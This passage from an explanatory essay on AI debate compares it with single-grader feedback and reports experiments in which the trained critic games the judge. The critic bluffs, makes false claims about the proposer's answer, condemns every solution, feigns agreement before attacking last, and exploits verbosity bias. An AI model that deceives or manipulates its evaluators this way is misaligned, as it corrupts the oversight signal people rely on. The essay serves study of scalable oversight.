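| It criticises and its own opinion counts as the verdict | 0.86 |

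A developer who only needs to label a fixed set of answers could therefore drop the smaller judge and save money. But the same model did better as a critic than as a judge, though its instructions differed between the two roles and the study didn't test this comparison directly. Part of the apparent benefit of debate may come from asking a model to find faults rather than give a verdict. A single grader could get that part of the benefit from a better prompt.

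During training, the policy could learn to exploit the critic's opinion, as it could any other grader. One remedy is to train the grader as well. Kenton and colleagues showed that their policy can learn to grade by freezing the proposer and rewarding the critic for classifying its answers correctly, which the critic then did reasonably well on new problems. But that reward required the answer key, and updating the judge while the policy trains would also need correct verdicts. The researchers mention such updating as an alternative to debate but haven't compared the two.

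If a developer can afford those labels, debate may have less to add. A critic helps a frozen judge partly by keeping the policy away from answers that fool the judge, and a judge trained on its mistakes would gradually stop being fooled by those answers. An opponent would still be useful for errors that the judge can't find however well it is trained.

Graders that reason at length, such as Whitehouse and colleagues' J1 judge, might need less help from a critic, and so might graders that check answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. Elasky and colleagues point out that methods for making machine labels more reliable often bring human experts back in, because somebody has to design the rubric. They also see rubric grading as a natural next test for debate. The two would combine easily, since a critic could argue that an answer fails a particular criterion. Nobody seems to have compared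 debate with a trained reasoning judge, a rubric grader or a regularly updated judge when each uses the same amount of computation.

### What an equal budget would buy

For labelling, the prices that Elasky and colleagues report show roughly how much to increase a single grader's budget for a fair comparison. One critique raised the cost of a verdict by about 30% for the large Qwen pair, 77% for Opus and 117% for Gemini. That extra money could pay for longer reasoning by the single grader or for a somewhat larger model.

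Studies of debate use small samples partly because they are expensive to run. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on debaters and about $3 on the judge, which comes to around $14,000 for the 28 questions. Each further round of argument would multiply the number of calls.

In Kenton and colleagues' training setup, debate takes about two critiques and 16 votes for each solution the policy learns from, while a single grader takes eight votes and no critiques. Under debate, the solution itself needs one critique and eight votes. About half of the batch trains the critic, which adds roughly one more debate per solution, with its own critique and eight votes. Several of those added critiques can share one solution, so fewer solutions have to be generated. The judge also has slightly more to read for each vote.

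The visible critiques are at most 150 words, so most of the critic's computation probably goes to private reasoning. A single grader with the same computation budget could cast eight more votes, but that would hardly help. Alternatively, a frozen copy of the policy could read every solution twice and reason about it at length before grading it. This would be the strongest baseline under premise 3, but the experiments don't include it.

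Debate needs longer training, which multiplies this computation, and a rebuttal increases it further. With three turns to train, each solution the policy learns from requires about 24 votes.

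## When the critic misleads the judge

Premise 4 of the sceptic's argument was that the judge's weaknesses limit debate and AI feedback alike. Under AI feedback, the policy exploits those weaknesses to get wrong answers accepted. In debate, the critic tries to get answers rejected, so it may learn to exploit the same judge to get correct ones rejected too.

This happened in an experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They worked on problems from the harder levels of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. Wells and colleagues compared four sources of reward: a verifiable reward, the judge without a critic, the judge after one critique, and the judge after a critique, a rebuttal and a final statement from the critic. They call the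 version without a critic "consultancy", but the proposer chooses its own answer, so it is closer to a single grader than to the consultancy described earlier.

Accuracy on new problems rose in all four runs. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate ended with higher accuracy than consultancy and lower accuracy than the verifiable reward, as Wells and colleagues had predicted. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the four curves were not clearly separate. That judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

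Meanwhile, in the longer debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer debates, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

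Wells and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't claim that debate beats the alternatives. Their published curves come from a single random seed, they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and they had no run with a frozen critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the policy could already solve most of these problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (about 575 words).

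The critic can also gain more by misleading the judge when the proposer is usually right. If 90% of the answers are correct, a critic that wins only when the answer is wrong can win at most 10% of its debates. It can win the other 90% only by misleading the judge, and that share grows as the proposer improves.

### Why the proposer can improve while the verdicts get worse

The update rule compares answers to the same problem with one another. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its eight rewards. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely, so a critic that lowers every score by the same amount does not change the update.

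Suppose 80% of the answers to a problem are correct, and the critic learns a style of attack that lowers the judge's acceptance rate by 40 percentage points for both correct and wrong answers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a correct answer | 90% | 50% |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 50% | 10% |
| Judge's accuracy | 82% | 58% |
| Average reward | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Correct answer's reward minus the average | +0.08 | +0.08 |
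| Wrong answer's reward minus the average | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The judge now rejects half of the correct answers, but on average the proposer learns exactly what it learned before. If *s* is the share of correct answers, and the judge accepts correct answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, a correct answer's reward exceeds the average by

(1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*).

Only the difference *a* − *b* matters here. Elasky and colleagues reported this difference as Youden's J. Arcadia Alignment compares such a judge to an imperfect reward model, which can also improve a policy as long as its signal is informative on average.

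The example also makes Kenton and colleagues' measure of reward hacking harder to interpret. The judge's MCC falls from 0.42 to 0.32, although the proposer's incentives haven't changed. A falling MCC under debate can therefore mean that the critic is fooling the judge without changing the proposer's incentives. It is more worrying under a single grader, where there is no critic to cause the fall.

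This protection weakens if the critic gets nearly every answer rejected, because *a* and *b* both approach zero and so does the difference between them. If the judge gives one verdict per answer and accepts 2% of correct answers and no wrong ones, there is an 85% chance that it rejects all eight answers to a problem even when all eight are correct. The proposer then learns nothing from that problem, because all eight rewards are equal. The signal also vanishes at higher acceptance rates if the judge responds only to the critic's tone. If bluffs work better against correct answers than honest critiques do against wrong ones, the ranking can reverse, and training then makes the proposer worse.

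Random errors are a separate danger because they don't lower all the scores together. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a formal study of debate as a way of learning, finds that noisy feedback from the verifier makes learning brittle. Accuracy can fall out of proportion to the verifier's unreliability.

### What happened without a word limit

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the critique's length. The critic began writing much longer text and soon won on almost every problem. They attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias, its tendency to find longer text more convincing. They report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed.

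There are no published curves for these runs, so the reason for the collapse is uncertain. A critic that wins nearly every debate gives the proposer almost the same reward for every answer, which would explain why accuracy stopped rising but not why it fell. Accuracy may have fallen because the judge rejected correct answers more readily than wrong ones, or because training the critic damaged the proposer's maths, since the two roles share one set of weights.

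To fix this, the researchers limited the critic's output, excluding its private reasoning, to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers describe limits of up to 150 words as effective.

A length limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error. In the earlier problem about the product of two sums, the critic stated without proof that a cubic equation had only one real root, whereas the proposer's answer required three. The judge worked through the algebra, but a weaker judge would have had to accept the claim without checking it. Short critiques therefore suit errors that are quick to confirm, such as a wrong sum or an input on which a program fails. If an error takes a page to demonstrate, the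 limit leaves most of the demonstration to the judge, which is the less capable model.

A word limit does not make the critic honest either. Against the weakened judge, which could not reason privately, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including false claims about what the proposer had written. When its objections were right, it had usually caught a copying mistake. Adding a rebuttal turned the judge's attention back to the mathematics, but the proposer then adopted the critic's emphatic, accusatory style.

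With that rebuttal, the weakened judge's reliability started lower but declined about as fast as the standard judge's did with a single critique. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the level of reliability. This fits the example above, in which the proposer still learned the same thing from a less accurate judge.

### A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth

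An alternative is to reward the critic only when the judge reaches the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a frozen proposer and the answer key. The critic had to defend correct solutions and refute wrong ones.

The critic learned slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for its own classifications, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge stuck too closely to its first assessment. The judge may also have already been right about most solutions, leaving the critic little to gain.

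Kenton and colleagues think that learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots is much easier than learning to persuade the judge of the truth. If so, this limits what debate can achieve, because the critic improves the rewards only to the extent that the judge responds to good arguments. The unlimited critic did not have comparable trouble persuading its judge, though the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

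Even if this reward worked better, it would need an answer key, and a developer who had one could train the policy directly on the key. The reward could still be useful for training a critic on maths and then using that critic on tasks without an answer key, but it is unknown whether the critic would remain truthful on those tasks.

### Does it matter if the critic misleads?

Kenton and colleagues mostly accept a one-sided critic because they deploy only the proposer's first answer. The critic sees that answer before attacking it, so the proposer has to write something that will withstand any attack. They call this conservative because it forces the proposer to make its solution overwhelmingly convincing from the start. Wells and colleagues likewise say it may be acceptable for verdicts to get worse if someone cares only about the quality of the proposals.

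A sceptic can reply that debate was supposed to stop judges from being swayed by emphasis. The original hope was that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. But here the proposer was often telling the truth and the critic misled the judge. The proposer couldn't reply in the two-turn version, so this isn't a full test of that hope. But in the longer debates of Wells and colleagues, the proposer did have a rebuttal, and the critic still won by speaking last.

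Kenton and colleagues concede part of this in the blog post, writing that the critic's hacking "does not necessarily inspire confidence" and that limiting the critic may also stop it from raising substantive objections. The judge could then miss subtle flaws in the proposer's answers, and those errors would affect the model that people use.

The sceptic is right that the weakness remains, but it harms the policy differently under the two methods. When a proposer fools a single grader, training reinforces wrong answers, whereas a critic that gets correct answers rejected about as often as wrong ones mostly slows training down. On the evidence so far, moving the exploitation to the critic is an improvement as long as the critic doesn't win nearly every debate.

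The argument that only the proposer matters has another gap. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one model plays both roles, so the model they would deploy has also earned rewards for bluffing in roughly half of each batch. If rewarding a model for cheating can make it more willing to cheat elsewhere, as they fear, rewarding it for misleading a judge might do the same. The maths experiments didn't test for this. Giving the critic separate weights would reduce the risk.

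### Simultaneous final statements

Wells and colleagues say the critic misleads the judge because the rules give it no incentive to be honest and always let it speak last. To fix the second problem, they propose that both debaters write their final statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.

Speaking last can help a debater because nobody gets to answer their final claims and the judge may favour whatever it read most recently. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because of earlier evidence from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) that taking turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

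Human judges may have the opposite bias, favouring the debater who speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged correctly 63% of the time when the debater defending the truth spoke first and 41% when they spoke second. In 72 cases without a planted cognitive bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. So a developer can't correct for speaking order with one rule for every judge, and a protocol tuned on a model judge might favour the wrong side when people audit it.

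Simultaneous statements would stop a critic from feigning agreement and saving its attack for the end. The critic would keep its other advantage, since it has to read the solution before criticising it. The judge also has to read one of the two statements first, so a developer would need to swap their order between votes. Giving the proposer the last word instead helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, but rebuttals made the selected Lean proofs less accurate in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, so a proposer who speaks last can mislead the judge too.

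### Penalties for unfounded critiques

The other proposal is a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer shows that a critique is unfounded. Suppose the critic earns 1 if the judge rejects the answer and loses 2 if the judge agrees that the critique was baseless. If a bluff against a correct answer succeeds 60% of the time and fails otherwise, it earns

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

on average, so the critic does better to concede. An honest critique that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and remains worthwhile.

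But these figures assume that the judge exposes bluffs four times as often as it wrongly dismisses honest critiques. If the judge also dismisses 40% of honest critiques, the penalty deters both kinds, and the proposer faces a single grader again. The penalty also gives the proposer a reason to call every critique baseless. The penalty works only if the judge can already tell bluffs from honest critiques fairly well.

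An external check can sometimes make that distinction instead of the judge. *RLAC* (2025) trains a generator against an adversarial critic and uses an external validator to supply the ground truth. For a program, that could mean running it on the input where the critic expects it to fail, so the critic couldn't win just by sounding emphatic. On coding tasks, *RLAC* scored higher on average than two earlier training methods while using only 9% of the training data. This solves the problem of unfounded critiques wherever such a check exists. No such check exists for objections that a summary is unfair or a research plan unwise, which only a judge's opinion can settle.

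### Stronger judges and cooperative critics

With Qwen3-30B as the judge, Wells and colleagues saw the same trend as with Llama, but it developed more slowly and was less extreme. So a stronger judge postpones the problem but may not eliminate it. Wells and colleagues now think AI companies may want their most capable models as judges anyway, because recent models seem no less aligned than earlier ones. They would limit this to debates whose final points people can settle, so that developers can train the judge to match human verdicts on those points.

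Using a stronger judge also makes debate less necessary. On code and logic problems, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is alone. A stronger judge is harder to outperform, and one good enough to resist bluffs will tend to find more errors alone. A panel of weaker judges isn't an obvious substitute, since larger panels of models did not significantly improve accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiments.

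A more radical change would be to have the debaters cooperate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that opposing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones, and suggests that developers explore cooperative training. A cooperating critic has no reason to attack a correct answer. But if the two debaters share a reward that depends on the judge's approval, both gain when the judge accepts a wrong answer, which is the problem the critic was meant to prevent. Kenton and colleagues point out that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only when both sides try as hard as they can to win.

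Wells and colleagues worry that each patch may only expose a subtler failure. Changing the rules can also fail simply because the debaters never learn the strategies the new rules are meant to reward, as happened with a carefully designed protocol in Guan and Hou's small-scale experiment. No published training run with a model judge seems to have tested simultaneous final statements or penalties for unfounded critiques, so the word limit is the only one of these restrictions supported by evidence from training.
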